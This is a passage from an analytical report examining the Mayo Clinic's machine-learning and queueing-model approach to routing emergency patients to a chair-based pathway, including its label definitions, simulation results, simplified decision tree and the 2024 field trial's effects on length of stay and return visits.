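A calibration check on this test set would not settle the question either, because nobody knows what proportion of patients truly needed a bed. The researchers fixed the mix of patients so that about 80% were labelled as needing one, the same proportion as in the whole dataset, but 98% of patients actually used one. A model whose predictions averaged 80% would be well calibrated against the labels but would underestimate actual bed use.

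### Going without a bed safely

Even the golden labels record only that a patient went home without using a bed, not whether that was safe. If a physician saw a patient in the pathway, missed a serious infection and sent the patient home, that visit would be labeled a success in the model's training data. The two rules have the same weakness, since they count going home as a good outcome. Excluding patients who returned within 72 hours and were then admitted would have removed some of these cases, but the label definitions don't do this.

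The labels also depend on which treatments Mayo could give a patient in a chair. Its physicians ruled out anyone who received intravenous medication or fluid because the pathway could not provide it. At Stony Brook, the triage team's nurse could place intravenous lines, so the same patient might have been suitable for a chair. A hospital like Stony Brook would need to create new labels and retrain the model, because adjusting the threshold would not correct the labels.

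The researchers have not tested the model on another hospital's patients, which they list as future work. When they simulated the pathway at Boston Medical Center, which has more low-acuity patients, they assumed the model would be as accurate there as in Arizona.

### Predicting something easier to observe

Other researchers have avoided the labelling problem by predicting outcomes that hospitals record for every patient. They built and tested both models below entirely on past visits, and staff have not used either one to route patients.

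Researchers at Kaiser Permanente Northern California trained a deep-learning model on 5.3 million adult visits to predict which patients are eligible for fast track. A patient counted as eligible if they went home, had no critical event and used at most one type of resource. These criteria fit 37% of all visits and 28% of visits at triage level 3. The researchers could label every patient without using the nurse's triage level, and they didn't use it as an input either, so the model avoids the circularity in Mayo's design.

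The Kaiser model predicted fast-track eligibility better from the main complaint and the nurse's free-text notes (AUC 0.84) than from age, sex and vital signs (0.70). Combining all the inputs raised the AUC to 0.87. Mayo's model uses the complaint category but not the free text, so adding the notes might improve it. However, about 15% of the Kaiser visits had no nurse's notes, and a model that uses them could be less accurate for patients whose notes are missing or short, such as those who speak a language with few interpreters.

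el Ariss, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a machine learning framework for improved resource allocation*, went further and predicted individual resources. They used 391,472 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and built 144 separate models for outcomes such as a particular blood test, scan or drug. The inputs were similar to Mayo's, except that they included home medications, the way the patient arrived and the complaint as free text, and left out the ESI level.

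The average AUC was 0.82, but the models raised many false alarms. On average, only about 3% of the patients flagged for a given drug received it. For imaging and procedures, the figure was 9%, despite an AUC of 0.85. Most alerts can easily be false when an outcome is rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients receive a drug, a model that flags 80 of them and 20% of the other patients raises 1,980 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alerts are right.

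The training method probably made this worse. For each outcome, el Ariss and colleagues discarded visits from the larger group until the training data were balanced. A model trained this way tends to overestimate the probability of rare outcomes unless someone corrects it afterwards.

Both models learn from what physicians ordered, so neither predicts whether a patient needs a bed. El Ariss and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect physicians' ordering habits. Some of the resources also have little to do with needing a bed. One of the Boston models predicts who will receive norepinephrine, a drug for dangerously low blood pressure, and those patients certainly need a bed. Another predicts who will receive an HIV drug they already take at home, usually as a tablet, which they could take sitting up.

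The patient with the swollen leg would be difficult for all three approaches. Mayo's rule would classify the patient as needing a bed. The Kaiser definition would exclude the patient from fast track because blood tests and a scan count as two types of resource. The Boston models might correctly predict both tests, but a physician or nurse would still have to decide whether the patient could wait for them in a chair.

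## How the Mayo Clinic turned scores into a routing rule

The Mayo researchers used a queueing model, a set of equations relating waiting times to arrivals and speed of service, to choose the risk-score threshold for sending patients to a chair in the vertical processing pathway (VPP) instead of a bed. In ordinary conditions, the threshold sends the lowest-scoring fifth of patients to the VPP. The researchers then approximated this rule with a short decision tree, which staff used in 2024 instead of the score. They measured the consequences of a wrong decision only in minutes, so the threshold doesn't account for harm to a patient who needed a bed.

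### The queueing model

The model in *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* has one physician, who divides their time between the main ED and the VPP. Each new patient goes first to one or the other. VPP patients who need a bed join the queue for the main ED, so they spend time in both. The rest go home from the VPP. Patients sent to the main ED stay there even if a chair would have been enough.

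| Symbol | Meaning | Value at Mayo |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Arrival rate, relative to what the main ED can handle | Varies by hour, always below 1 |
| μV | Speed of the VPP relative to the main ED | 6 to 8 |
| α | Share of all patients who need no bed | 0.1985 |
| k1 | Share of low-scoring patients who need a bed anyway | 0.2469 |
| τ | Routing threshold: the share of patients, lowest scores first, who go to the VPP | To be chosen |
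| p(τ) | Share of VPP patients who turn out to need a bed | Depends on τ |
| q(τ) | Share of main-ED patients who needed no bed | Depends on τ |

The unit of time is one average treatment in the main ED, which takes 120 to 160 minutes depending on the hour. Physicians aim to finish a VPP visit in 20 minutes, so the VPP is six to eight times as fast. The calculations below use a μV of 7, which corresponds to a 140-minute treatment in the main ED.

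If λ is 0.6 and every patient goes to the main ED, the main ED is busy 60% of the time. In practice, a physician looks after several patients at once, so λ is better understood as how close the department is to its limit than as a number of patients per hour.

### From an AUC to misrouted patients

With a real score, the probability of needing a bed rises gradually from patients who almost certainly don't need one to patients who certainly do. The researchers replaced this gradual rise with two probabilities. Patients in the lowest-scoring 19.85% all have the same probability of needing a bed, k1. The remaining patients share a higher probability, set so that 80.15% of all patients need a bed. With Mayo's values, the two probabilities are 24.7% and 93.9%.

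Nobody measured k1 directly. The researchers worked it out from the model's AUC with this formula:

AUC = 1 − k1 / (2(1 − α))

Of the patients who need no bed, 24.7% have scores above the step, and of those who need one, 6.1% have scores below it. Because there is only one step, the model can't distinguish between patients on the same side of it. If one of them needs a bed and the other doesn't, it ranks the pair correctly half the time. The AUC is therefore 1 minus half the sum of the two error rates, or 1 − (0.247 + 0.061)/2 = 0.846, the figure for the random forest.

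For any threshold up to α, the misrouting rates are:

p(τ) = k1

q(τ) = (α − τ(1 − k1)) / (1 − τ)

If the threshold equals α, 1,000 arrivals divide up as follows.

| Sent to | Need a bed | Need no bed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPP | 49 | 150 | 199 |
| Main ED | 752 | 49 | 801 |

The two errors are equal in number because the VPP receives exactly as many patients as need no bed, so each patient wrongly sent there leaves one suitable patient in the main ED.

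About a quarter of the VPP patients would therefore still need a bed. In early 2024, before the new rule, physicians in the new building picked only 3.6% of all patients, and 30% of those they picked took a bed. The score's main expected advantage is therefore that it would select five times as many patients with a similar error rate.

All of this assumes that the labels α is based on are correct. If a third of the 150 patients labeled as not needing a bed had actually needed one, 99 of the 199 VPP patients (about half) would be in the wrong place.

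### Counting the cost in minutes

The researchers assign a delay to each kind of misrouting. A patient wrongly sent to the VPP is delayed by the length of a VPP visit (1/μV, which is 20 minutes). A patient wrongly sent to the main ED is delayed by the difference in length between a main ED stay and a VPP visit.

The stay in the main ED depends on how many patients end up there. Their arrival rate is λE = λ(1 − τ + τp(τ)), which counts those sent directly and those who come on from the VPP. The average stay, including the queue, is 1/(1 − λE). It is two treatment times when the main ED is half busy and ten when it is 90% busy. The total cost per arriving patient is:

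τp(τ) × 1/μV + (1 − τ)q(τ) × [1/(1 − λE) − 1/μV]

The best threshold is the τ that minimizes this sum. Feizi and colleagues prove that each combination of crowding, VPP speed, patient mix and score accuracy has exactly one best threshold.

This is a simplified version of their model. In the full version, the physician leaves the VPP for stretches to work in the main ED, and VPP patients wait in the meantime. The full version's equations were too complicated to solve for a general answer, so the researchers assumed that VPP patients never wait for the physician to return or for one another. They accounted for those waits in a simulation.

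### Why crowding raises the threshold

The table below shows the total hours of delay from misrouting per 1,000 arrivals, calculated with the formula for three simple policies at two levels of crowding.

| Who goes to the VPP first | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,092 | 1,787 |
| The lowest-scoring 19.85% | 234 | 316 |
| Everybody | 267 | 267 |

Sending everyone to the VPP adds the same total delay however busy the department is, because about 800 patients who need a bed each lose 20 minutes. Sending only the low-scoring patients leaves 49 people in the main ED who don't need to be there, and their stay lengthens with the queue, from 286 minutes at a λ of 0.6 to 387 minutes at 0.75. At some point, sending everyone to the VPP takes less total patient time than letting those 49 wait.

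With a μV of 7, the best threshold stays at 0.1985 until λ reaches about 0.64. It then climbs quickly, reaching 1 when λ is about 0.71. At a threshold of 1, every patient goes to the VPP first, and the pathway works much like a physician in triage. A faster VPP also raises the best threshold. If VPP visits were more than about 16 times as fast as main-ED treatment, then under the formula, everyone would go there first at any level of crowding.

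A less accurate score can also raise the threshold, which is harder to accept because a hospital worried about safety would probably respond to a poor score by sending fewer patients to the VPP. At Mayo's VPP speed, the formula sends everyone to the VPP first whenever the AUC is below about 0.64, even in a quiet department. A 20-minute visit spares one patient in five a treatment of 140 minutes or more, an average saving of at least 28 minutes per visit, so the visits save time overall even if the score is useless.

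The published abstract of *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* says the policy minimises length of stay, but the cost formula includes the delays of misrouted patients and omits the extra waiting that crowding causes for patients who belonged in the main ED. With the same simplified equations, minimising the average stay of all patients would send everyone to the VPP first once λ reached about 0.43, rather than 0.71. The published threshold is therefore more cautious than its stated aim implies, but this caution did not come from weighing the clinical risks.

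The VPP was also too small to see everyone first. The old ED averaged 4.6 arrivals an hour, but its single VPP room could take only three patients an hour at 20 minutes each. The lowest-scoring fifth, about one patient an hour, would fit easily.

At the busier Boston Medical Center, the researchers found that the best policy would change during the day. With Mayo's VPP speed and scaled-up arrivals, the formula gave a threshold of α from 4 p.m. to 9 a.m., while from 9:30 a.m. to 3 p.m. all patients would go to the VPP first. The threshold took intermediate values during the transitions between these periods.

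### Adding a penalty for harm

The cost formula assigns the same cost to 20 minutes in a chair whether the patient has a bleeding ulcer or a sprained wrist. One way to include safety is to add a penalty, h, for each patient who goes to the VPP but needs a bed. This adds h × τp(τ) to the cost per arrival. The calculation that follows is an illustration and does not come from the Mayo researchers.

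Take a λ of 0.6 and a μV of 7, where the best threshold without a penalty is 0.1985. Lowering it slightly moves a few low-scoring patients from the VPP to the main ED. Most of them need no bed, so they stay longer than necessary and lengthen the queue for others. For each patient moved, the delay cost rises by 1.49 treatment times, or 208 minutes. In return, the department avoids the penalty for the 24.69% of them who needed a bed. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if:

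h > [(1 − k1)(1 − λ(1 − α)) / (1 − λE)² − 1/μV] / k1

With these values, the right-hand side is (0.7531 × 0.5191 / 0.4897² − 0.1429) / 0.2469, or 6.02 treatment times. Under the formula, fewer people would be seated only if each misrouted patient counted as more than about 14 hours of delay. Above 9.3 treatment times, or nearly 22 hours, the pathway would close.

The 14-hour safety margin is narrower than it sounds because h is an average over all misrouted patients, and a rare disaster can dominate it. Suppose each death means ten lost years of life, and an hour of lost life counts the same as an hour of waiting. Then one death per 6,200 misrouted patients is enough to bring h to 14 hours. At the old ED's volume of about 40,000 visits a year, that would be roughly one death every three years. Most people would rather wait an hour than lose an hour of life, so the tolerable rate is lower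 than that.

The model's single step also inflates the margin. It gives a patient just below the threshold the same 24.7% risk as the lowest-scoring patient in the department, but with a real score, patients just below the threshold are the riskiest in the VPP. If half of those patients needed a bed, and the total number of misrouted patients stayed the same, a penalty of 4.4 hours would be enough to lower the threshold. One death per 20,000 misrouted patients would produce a penalty that large.

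In a crowded department, with a λ of 0.75, everyone goes to the VPP first under the formula, but a penalty h of about six minutes returns the threshold to 0.1985. Sending everyone there first saves little, and the saving comes from sending about 750 more patients per 1,000 who need a bed. The case for seating the lowest-scoring fifth is therefore much more robust than the case for seating everyone when the department is busy.

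For some patients h could be negative, because patients who don't go to the VPP often wait for a bed without being examined. The sign of h depends on whether the VPP visit delays getting a bed or only takes up time the patient would have spent waiting for one.

### What the simulation predicted

Feizi and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by building a computer simulation of the old Mayo ED. It included several physicians, arrival rates that changed by hour and triage level, boarding for admitted patients, and artificial patients with the same mix of characteristics as the real ones. They ran it for ten simulated years, discarded the first three, and compared four ways of choosing VPP patients.

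| How patients are chosen for the VPP | Mean LOS, all patients | Main ED | VPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians choose, as before | 217 | 228 | 172 |
| Score chooses, triage level sets the order | 177 | 202 | 80 |
| Score chooses and sets the order | 175 | 200 | 79 |
| Triage level alone: all level 4 and 5 patients | 195 | 218 | 89 |

The values are in minutes and follow the order of the bars in the appendix's chart. The accompanying text gives 177 minutes for the rule that uses the score for both decisions, so the researchers may have swapped the two middle values in either the chart or the text, but the difference is trivial.

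Moving from physicians' choices to the score saves about 40 minutes, but apparently 22 of those minutes can be saved without a model, by seating every level 4 and 5 patient. The score adds about 18. In the 2023 working-paper version of *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments*, the score's result was similar, at about 180 minutes, but using triage level alone gave 208, so the score's extra benefit was 28 minutes. Between the two versions, the researchers changed which patients they counted as needing no bed, which may explain the difference.

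The baseline is uncertain too. When the researchers checked the simulation against hospital records, both showed a mean LOS of 238 minutes. But the comparison of routing rules uses a baseline of 217 minutes, and the appendix doesn't explain the 21-minute gap, which is larger than the benefit of adding the score to triage level. Another table in the appendix lists the score-based design at 204 minutes, although the table is described as using the same policy. The simulation is therefore more useful for ranking the rules than for predicting minutes saved.

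Even the ranking may be unfair to physicians. In the simulation, the chance that a physician picks a patient depends only on the triage level and the hour. Real physicians also considered the complaint, and favoured patients with skin, arm and leg problems. The simulated physicians sent about 6% of patients to the VPP, while routing by score sent about 20%. Some of the 40 minutes therefore comes from using the VPP more, which a department could do without a score.

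For Boston Medical Center, the chart appears to show mean length of stay falling from 384 to 140 minutes. In the baseline, the VPP queue kept growing for as long as the simulation ran, so almost any rule that relieved it would look impressive by comparison.

### Against fast track and a physician in triage

The researchers also simulated the two established alternatives, using the old Mayo ED's patients and artificial populations whose average urgency was higher or lower. The table gives mean LOS in minutes. A higher average ESI level means the patients were less urgent.

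| Mean ESI level | Fast track | Physician in triage | VPP with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.39 | 275 | Unstable | 261 |
| 2.76 | 234 | 1,277 | 208 |
| 2.8 (Mayo) | 233 | 785 | 204 |
| 3.03 | Unstable | 261 | 210 |
| 3.37 | Unstable | 174 | Unstable |

The VPP does best in four of the five populations. Feizi and colleagues conclude that it suits trauma centres and teaching hospitals, and that a physician in triage may suit community hospitals with many low-acuity patients.

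The simulation favoured fast track on staffing by adding half as many physicians as the main ED already had, but fast track was still 29 minutes slower with Mayo's patients. However, each fast-track physician could treat only one patient at a time, and real fast-track clinicians rarely work that way.

The simulated mean stay of 785 minutes (over 13 hours) with a physician in triage is hard to take seriously. Stays were that long because the researchers kept two physicians at triage at all times and removed two from the main ED whenever more than two were on duty there, so the main ED could barely keep up. A manager who saw stays approaching 13 hours would move a physician back. A physician in triage did speed up decisions in the randomised trials that Youssef and colleagues reviewed, but those trials added staff and the simulation didn't. The simulated result is mainly a warning against moving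 scarce physicians to triage.

The last row also conflicts with the queueing model. Under the model's formula, a VPP that receives everyone should perform like a physician in triage, so the best threshold should never do much worse than that. It did much worse in the simulation because so many patients qualified for the VPP that its queue, which the formula omits, grew without limit.

### The decision tree that replaced the score

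To use the score live, the hospital would have had to build the model into its electronic record and adjust the threshold each hour for arrivals and staffing. The researchers judged that this would take too much money and reorganisation, so they looked for a rule that staff could apply from memory. They built it in three steps:

1. They marked each patient in the simulation data according to whether the ED was over capacity at triage.
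2. They used the queueing model's policy to assign each patient one of three routes: the main ED, the VPP with priority, or the VPP only if nobody else was waiting for it.
3. They trained a decision tree to predict the assigned route from a few facts known at triage.

The tree learned to imitate the policy, and the researchers revised it with the hospital's physicians and nurses. The final version has three rules:

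- Patients at ESI level 4 or 5 go to the VPP with priority.
- Patients at level 3 with a skin, urinary or eye complaint also go to the VPP with priority.
- Everyone else goes to the main ED. If the department is over capacity and nobody with priority is waiting for the VPP, they can go there first.

The tree chose a different route from the full policy for 4.3% of patients outside its training data. That is 43 in every 1,000, nearly as many as the 49 whom the policy itself would wrongly send to the VPP. The figure measures only how closely the tree copies the policy, including its mistakes, so some of the deviations may be improvements.

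The final tree retains little of the machine learning. Age and vital signs affect the routing only as far as the nurse considered them when setting the triage level. A frail 85-year-old at level 4 after a minor fall therefore goes to the VPP with the same priority as a 20-year-old with a sprained ankle. The patient with the swollen leg and the 22-year-old with abdominal pain are both at level 3 with other complaints, so both go to the main ED, although the first might have needed only a chair.

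When the department isn't over capacity, the tree routes patients the same way as the rule "seat levels 4 and 5", except for level 3 patients with one of the three complaints. Those complaints account for 9.2% of visits at all levels, so they change the route for fewer than one patient in ten. The 11-minute reduction in the 2024 field test is therefore evidence about a consistent rule based mostly on triage level, and only indirectly about the score.

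### When the department is over capacity

The tree replaces λ with a yes-or-no switch that the hospital already used. The ED counts as over capacity when it meets the hospital's definition of "major overcapacity", which requires any one of the following:

- patients have waited in the waiting room for more than 90 minutes
- more than 20 patients are in the waiting room
- more than 40 patients have arrived in two hours
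- the ED has at least 20 more patients than available beds
- the team leader decides that it is over capacity

A switch like this is easy to apply, but boarding alone can trigger it, because boarders count towards the total. The last criterion also lets one person change the routing of every patient in the waiting room.

The most questionable part of the tree is its over-capacity rule, which applies to level 1 and 2 patients even though the tree otherwise keeps them out of the VPP. The new ED's charge nurses hold a few beds for critical arrivals, so the rule should seldom affect a level 1 patient, but the tree doesn't prevent it.

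The rule is easier to defend for level 2 patients because it is meant to start their treatment before a bed is free. Someone with chest pain who faces a 90-minute wait is better off with an early electrocardiogram and blood tests. After the visit, however, the patient is at risk in a full waiting room, where staff have little time to repeat the vital signs and may feel reassured because a physician has seen the patient. The early visit makes the patient safer only if staff still treat them as needing the next free bed.

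## The 2024 field test at Mayo Clinic Arizona

After staff at Mayo Clinic Arizona began routing patients with the decision tree in spring 2024, mean length of stay fell from 258.7 to 248.0 minutes. This drop of 10.75 minutes, or 4.2%, is much smaller than the 18% forecast by the simulation of the old building. Some of the drop probably came from the new routing, but the department was also less busy during the trial. Most of the extra patients in chairs were at triage level 4, and a hospital could have seated them without a model. The safety data rule out a large amount of harm, but not a smaller amount.

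### Five weeks before and five weeks after

The hospital ran the test in its new 56-bed department, which sees about 56,000 patients a year. From 1 February to 5 March, physicians continued to choose patients for the VPP at their own discretion. Staff then had three weeks of training through virtual sessions and emails, and followed the tree from 27 March to 30 April. Hodgson and colleagues compared 5,522 visits before the training with 5,493 after it. The study had no control hospital, and the researchers did not randomise patients, shifts or days.

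Physicians and triage nurses worked from a diagram of the tree. They never saw a patient's risk score, and no software applied the rules for them. "Our goal wasn't to add technology to the emergency department," Feizi said in *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the society that publishes *Management Science*.

| | Before | During the trial |
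|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5,522 | 5,493 |
| Arrival to departure (LOS), minutes | 258.7 | 248.0 |
| Arrival to disposition decision, minutes | 176.5 | 168.6 |
| Mean triage level | 2.88 | 2.90 |
| Mean age | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| Discharged | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Left unseen or against advice | 0.47% | 0.64% |
| Returned within 72 hours | 3.89% | 3.84% |
| Returned within 72 hours and admitted | 2.37% | 2.17% |

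About 8 of the 10.75 minutes came before the disposition decision, when routing affects the visit most directly. The other 3 came afterwards, while admitted patients waited for inpatient beds and discharged patients waited for paperwork. A better supply of inpatient beds could explain those 3 minutes, although VPP patients may also leave faster once a physician discharges them.

### How large the reduction was

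The researchers used regression to estimate the percentage change in LOS after accounting for triage level, age, complaint, physician, tests, disposition, staffing, crowding and time of day. They repeated the analysis on matched data, selecting visits from the two periods so that the groups were similar. The table converts their percentages into minutes using the mean LOS before the trial.

| Comparison | Visits | Reduction | Minutes |
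|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference | 11,015 | 4.2% | 10.75 |
| Regression on all visits | 11,015 | 2.9% to 3.6% | 7.5 to 9.4 |
| Matched mainly on physician | 5,158 | 4.0% to 4.6% | 10.4 to 11.9 |
| Matched mainly on complaint | 5,976 | 3.8% to 4.4% | 9.9 to 11.4 |
| Matched on propensity score | 10,926 | 2.6% to 2.7% | 6.6 to 6.9 |

Hodgson and colleagues give the adjusted range as 7.5 to 11.9 minutes, which leaves out the propensity-score results in Feizi and colleagues' appendix. Propensity-score matching pairs visits that have similar estimated probabilities of falling in the trial period, given their characteristics. It kept nearly all the visits, while the other two kinds of matching dropped about half.

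One weakness of the propensity-score estimate is that it may use some pre-trial patients as matches several times, because one physician saw about 38 patients before the trial and 214 during it. The regression on all visits is probably the most informative estimate, because it uses every visit exactly once.

The 95% confidence interval for the simple difference would be about 6 to 15 minutes if every visit were independent. Visits on the same day are related, however, because patients share the same staff, queue and inpatient beds. If 3% of the variation in LOS were between days, daily averages would have a standard deviation of about 20 minutes, which seems plausible for an emergency department. The interval would then widen to roughly 0 to 21 minutes. The researchers could not adjust for this because they had no dates for individual visits.

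### Who went to the pathway

The number of patients who went first to the VPP rose from 200 (3.6% of visits) to 679 (12.4%). The percentages in the table are shares of all patients in each group.

| Triage level | Before | During the trial | Extra patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 (0.3%) | 7 (0.5%) | 3 |
| 3, with a skin, urinary or eye complaint | 3 (1.2%) | 21 (8.6%) | 18 |
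| 3, with any other complaint | 47 (1.6%) | 163 (5.3%) | 116 |
| 4 | 139 (18.1%) | 469 (60.0%) | 330 |
| 5 | 7 (20.0%) | 19 (82.6%) | 12 |
| All | 200 (3.6%) | 679 (12.4%) | 479 |

Staff sent three in five level 4 patients to the VPP, up from fewer than one in five. The average number of patients in the VPP at each time of day implies that visits lasted about 19 minutes per patient, close to the 20-minute target.

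Adherence was still only moderate. The tree prioritized about 1,048 of the trial's patients, and staff sent 509 of them (49%) to the VPP. Staff almost never used the pathway between midnight and 6 a.m., but only about 8% of patients arrived then, so the night hours explain little of the non-adherence.

Staff had the most trouble with level 3 patients who had skin, urinary or eye complaints, the group the machine-learning model had identified. They sent only 21 of about 243 of these patients (about 9%), not far above the 5.3% rate for other level 3 patients, who had no priority. Hodgson and colleagues note that staff had to interpret the rules themselves, and suggest building the recommendation into the triage software. They also caution that sending more of these patients might have unintended effects.

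Another 170 patients in the VPP had no priority under the tree, which allowed staff to send such patients there when the ED was over capacity. Hodgson and colleagues presume that this is what happened, but they do not report how often the ED was over capacity, so readers cannot check how many of the 170 were routed according to the rule. They also do not report how many of the 679 went on to need a bed, which would be the most direct measure of misrouting.

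### Would a plain triage-level rule have done as much?

A hospital could probably seat as many extra patients, or nearly as many, without the risk score. Levels 4 and 5 account for 342 of the 479 extra patients, and a hospital could select those patients by the triage level the nurse has already assigned. The 116 extra level 3 patients with other complaints seem to have come mostly from the over-capacity rule, which came out of the queueing analysis but which staff could apply without a score.

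This leaves the 18 extra patients with skin, urinary or eye complaints. If each one went home 20 minutes earlier, that would save 360 minutes across 5,493 visits, or about four seconds per visit. Freeing their beds earlier would also save other patients some time, but 18 beds over five weeks is only about one every two days.

The simulation predicted that the score would save about 18 minutes more than a triage-level rule could. The trial did not test that prediction, because staff used a simplified rule and rarely applied the part most clearly derived from the score. The low rate of use does not show that the score is useless, because full adherence would have sent about 220 more patients to the VPP, and their outcomes there are unknown.

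The project may have helped less directly, by persuading physicians to seat level 4 patients consistently. Physicians at Mayo could always seat these patients, but had done so for fewer than one in five. A recommendation based on 49,350 of the hospital's own visits, followed by three weeks of training, may have changed that. This would be a benefit, but a department could also get it from a written rule and a determined medical director.

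### Can 479 patients account for the reduction?

The total reduction was about 59,000 minutes (10.75 minutes for each of 5,493 visits). Spread over the 479 extra VPP patients, that is about 123 minutes each.

Feizi and colleagues found that, among priority-group patients who went home without intravenous treatment during the trial, those sent to the VPP stayed 19.4 minutes less than similar patients in the main ED. A regression on nearly all of the trial's patients implies a difference of about 39 minutes for those in the priority groups. Staff chose whom to send and may have chosen the simplest cases, so both figures could overstate the time saved. Even if these savings applied to all 479 extra patients, they would explain only 1.7 to 3.4 of the 10.75 minutes.

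The rest would have to come from freeing beds for other people. If all 56 beds are full and a patient who would have used one for two hours sits in a chair instead, everyone behind that patient gets a bed about two minutes sooner (120 divided by 56) until the queue clears. To make up the difference, each extra VPP patient would have to shorten the wait for about 40 to 50 others, the number who arrive in four or five hours of an afternoon.

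That could happen on a very busy day. But on an average afternoon before the trial, only about 44 patients were in treatment or waiting to leave, so the department should often have had free beds, unless it lacked the staff to use them. The manuscript of *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* reports that the medical team did notice that low-acuity patients no longer took up rooms and that physicians could see sicker patients sooner. This is the expected mechanism, but it seems too weak to produce the whole reduction.

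The broader regression's coefficients imply that, in the main ED, patients in the priority groups stayed about 50 minutes less than the others. This also conflicts with the queueing model's assumption that patients suited to the VPP stay as long as everyone else in the main ED, although Feizi and colleagues conclude that the trial supports that assumption. The model therefore overstates how long these patients occupy a main-ED bed.

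### What else changed that spring

Daily arrivals fell by 3.4%, from 162.4 to 156.9. By Little's law, the decreases in arrivals and LOS together should have reduced the average number of patients in the department by about 7%, and the recorded averages fell by about 8%. Almost half of the reduction therefore came from fewer arrivals, which the tree did not cause.

Fewer arrivals also shorten stays. In the Mayo queueing model, a 3.4% drop in arrivals at a department running at 60% of its limit would cut the average stay by nearly 5%, more than the entire reduction in the trial. A real department, with many physicians and beds, should be less sensitive than the model. But physician hours also rose slightly, from 111.8 to 113.9 a day, so each patient had about 5% more physician time. Neither the drop in arrivals nor the rise in physician hours was statistically significant, but a comparison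 of two periods of about five weeks each can easily miss differences large enough to change length of stay by a few minutes.

Nurse hours fell by 3%. Feizi and colleagues suggest that the new protocol caused the drop, because the hospital adjusts nurse staffing to the number of patients in the ED. But arrivals fell by almost the same proportion, which would explain the drop at least as well.

As the season changed, upper respiratory symptoms fell from 5.0% of visits before the trial to 4.0% during it. The patients were otherwise very similar in age, triage level and most complaints, and the researchers had chosen the dates with that in mind. The mix of physicians changed more, but adjusting for who treated each patient made the estimated reduction slightly larger, so faster physicians do not seem to explain it.

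Hodgson and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new protocol and conclude that changes in patients or staffing did not drive it. This conclusion is too strong because, although their regression adjusts for staffing and for how crowded the ED was when each patient arrived, it cannot adjust for unrecorded changes, such as a faster laboratory, a change in how wards accept patients, or staff growing used to a building little more than a year old.

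### The missing dates

The hospital's privacy rules prevented the researchers from linking patients to calendar dates. They argue that time of day, staffing and crowding capture most of the differences between days. Not knowing the day of the week hardly matters, because the trial covered each weekday five times and the earlier period did the same, except that it included only four Wednesdays.

A gradual trend is a bigger problem. The midpoints of the two periods are eight weeks apart, so a steady fall in LOS of 1.3 minutes a week since February would by itself produce a 10-minute difference. A chart of weekly averages would show whether LOS dropped when staff started using the tree or was already falling. The hospital could publish one without revealing any patient's treatment date.

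The trial also lasted only five weeks. Staff had just finished training and knew that the hospital was watching the results, and people often work differently when they know they are being observed (the Hawthorne effect). Hodgson and colleagues acknowledge this. The hospital was still using the pathway in early 2026, but that does not show whether the reduction in LOS lasted.

The researchers recommend a stronger design for future work, either a study at two similar departments at the same time or something closer to a randomised trial. A second department that wasn't using the tree would have shown how much length of stay fell that spring for other reasons.

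### Adjusting for things the protocol may have changed

Regression adjustment is meant to remove differences that existed before patients were routed. The Mayo regressions also adjust for several things that happened afterwards, including scans, intravenous treatment and whether the patient was admitted. The researchers used the same variables for matching.

This can hide a real benefit. Suppose a physician in the VPP decides that a patient with a sprained wrist doesn't need the X-ray they would have had in a bed, and the patient leaves 40 minutes earlier. The regression compares this patient with others who had no X-ray, so its estimate of the pathway's effect leaves out the time saved by avoiding one. If physicians started to scan only sicker patients, the estimate could also be too high or too low, because the scanned patients in the two periods would no longer be comparable.

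This bias is probably small. The share of patients who had an X-ray fell from 45.6% to 44.1%, and the share with an ultrasound rose from 11.8% to 12.5%. CT scans, intravenous treatment and admissions changed by less than one percentage point.

The adjustment for crowding is harder to judge. The VPP is mainly meant to shorten the queue, and a regression that holds the number of waiting patients constant removes that benefit from the estimate. But the queue was also shorter because fewer people arrived, and the estimate should exclude that part. The regression can't separate the two effects. Adjusting for the number of recent arrivals, which routing does not affect, would have been better.

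### What the return visits can rule out

The trial's main safety measure was the share of patients who came back within 72 hours and were then admitted. This share was 2.37% before the trial (about 131 patients) and 2.17% during it (about 119 patients). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.76 percentage points to a rise of 0.36.

A rise of 0.36 points sounds negligible, but it is an average over the whole department, and 91% of patients would have followed the same route with or without the tree. If the entire rise came from the 479 extra VPP patients, it would work out as follows:

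- 0.36% of 5,493 visits is about 20 additional patients who returned and were admitted.
- 20 out of 479 is about 4 percentage points.
- If these patients' usual rate was close to the department's 2.4%, it would have risen to about 6.5%.

The data are therefore compatible with a near-tripling of serious returns among the patients whose care changed, and equally compatible with an improvement. There is no particular reason to believe that returns tripled, but the lack of a significant difference in the department's overall rate is weak evidence about these patients. For all 72-hour returns, with or without admission, the upper end of the interval is 0.67 percentage points, which would be nearly 8 points among the extra VPP patients.

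Hodgson and colleagues do not compare return rates among level 4 patients before and during the trial. That comparison would have been more informative, because the tree changed the route of about 42% of these patients. The roughly 780 level 4 patients in each period would still be too few to detect a modest increase in a rare event.

Most of the adjusted analyses show almost no change in returns. In the propensity-matched data, however, returns with admission fell by 0.9 percentage points. This is about three times the standard error, although the published table does not mark it as significant. The new routing is very unlikely to have caused a fall that large, because the department's rate would have dropped by only about 0.2 points even if none of the 479 extra patients had returned. The more likely cause is that the matching used a few pre-trial patients repeatedly.

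### Harms that return visits miss

Feizi and colleagues defend 72-hour returns as a common indicator of quality, and they are easy to count. But a patient has to leave the hospital, get worse within three days, survive and come back to the same department before the measure registers anything, unless the hospital also has other hospitals' records. It misses many of the ways in which a wrong seat could hurt someone:

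- A frail 85-year-old at level 4 faints in the waiting room between tests and breaks a hip. The hospital admits the patient during the same visit, so there is no return.
- A patient with an infection needs intravenous antibiotics but goes to the VPP first and then waits for a bed. The treatment starts late, and the patient spends longer in intensive care.
- A physician sends home the patient with the swollen leg after missing a blood clot, and the patient dies at home or goes to a different hospital.
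- A missed fracture or tumour comes to light at a clinic three weeks later.
- A physician is in the VPP when a patient in a main-ED bed deteriorates. This patient never sat in a chair, so even a perfect follow-up of VPP patients would miss the harm.
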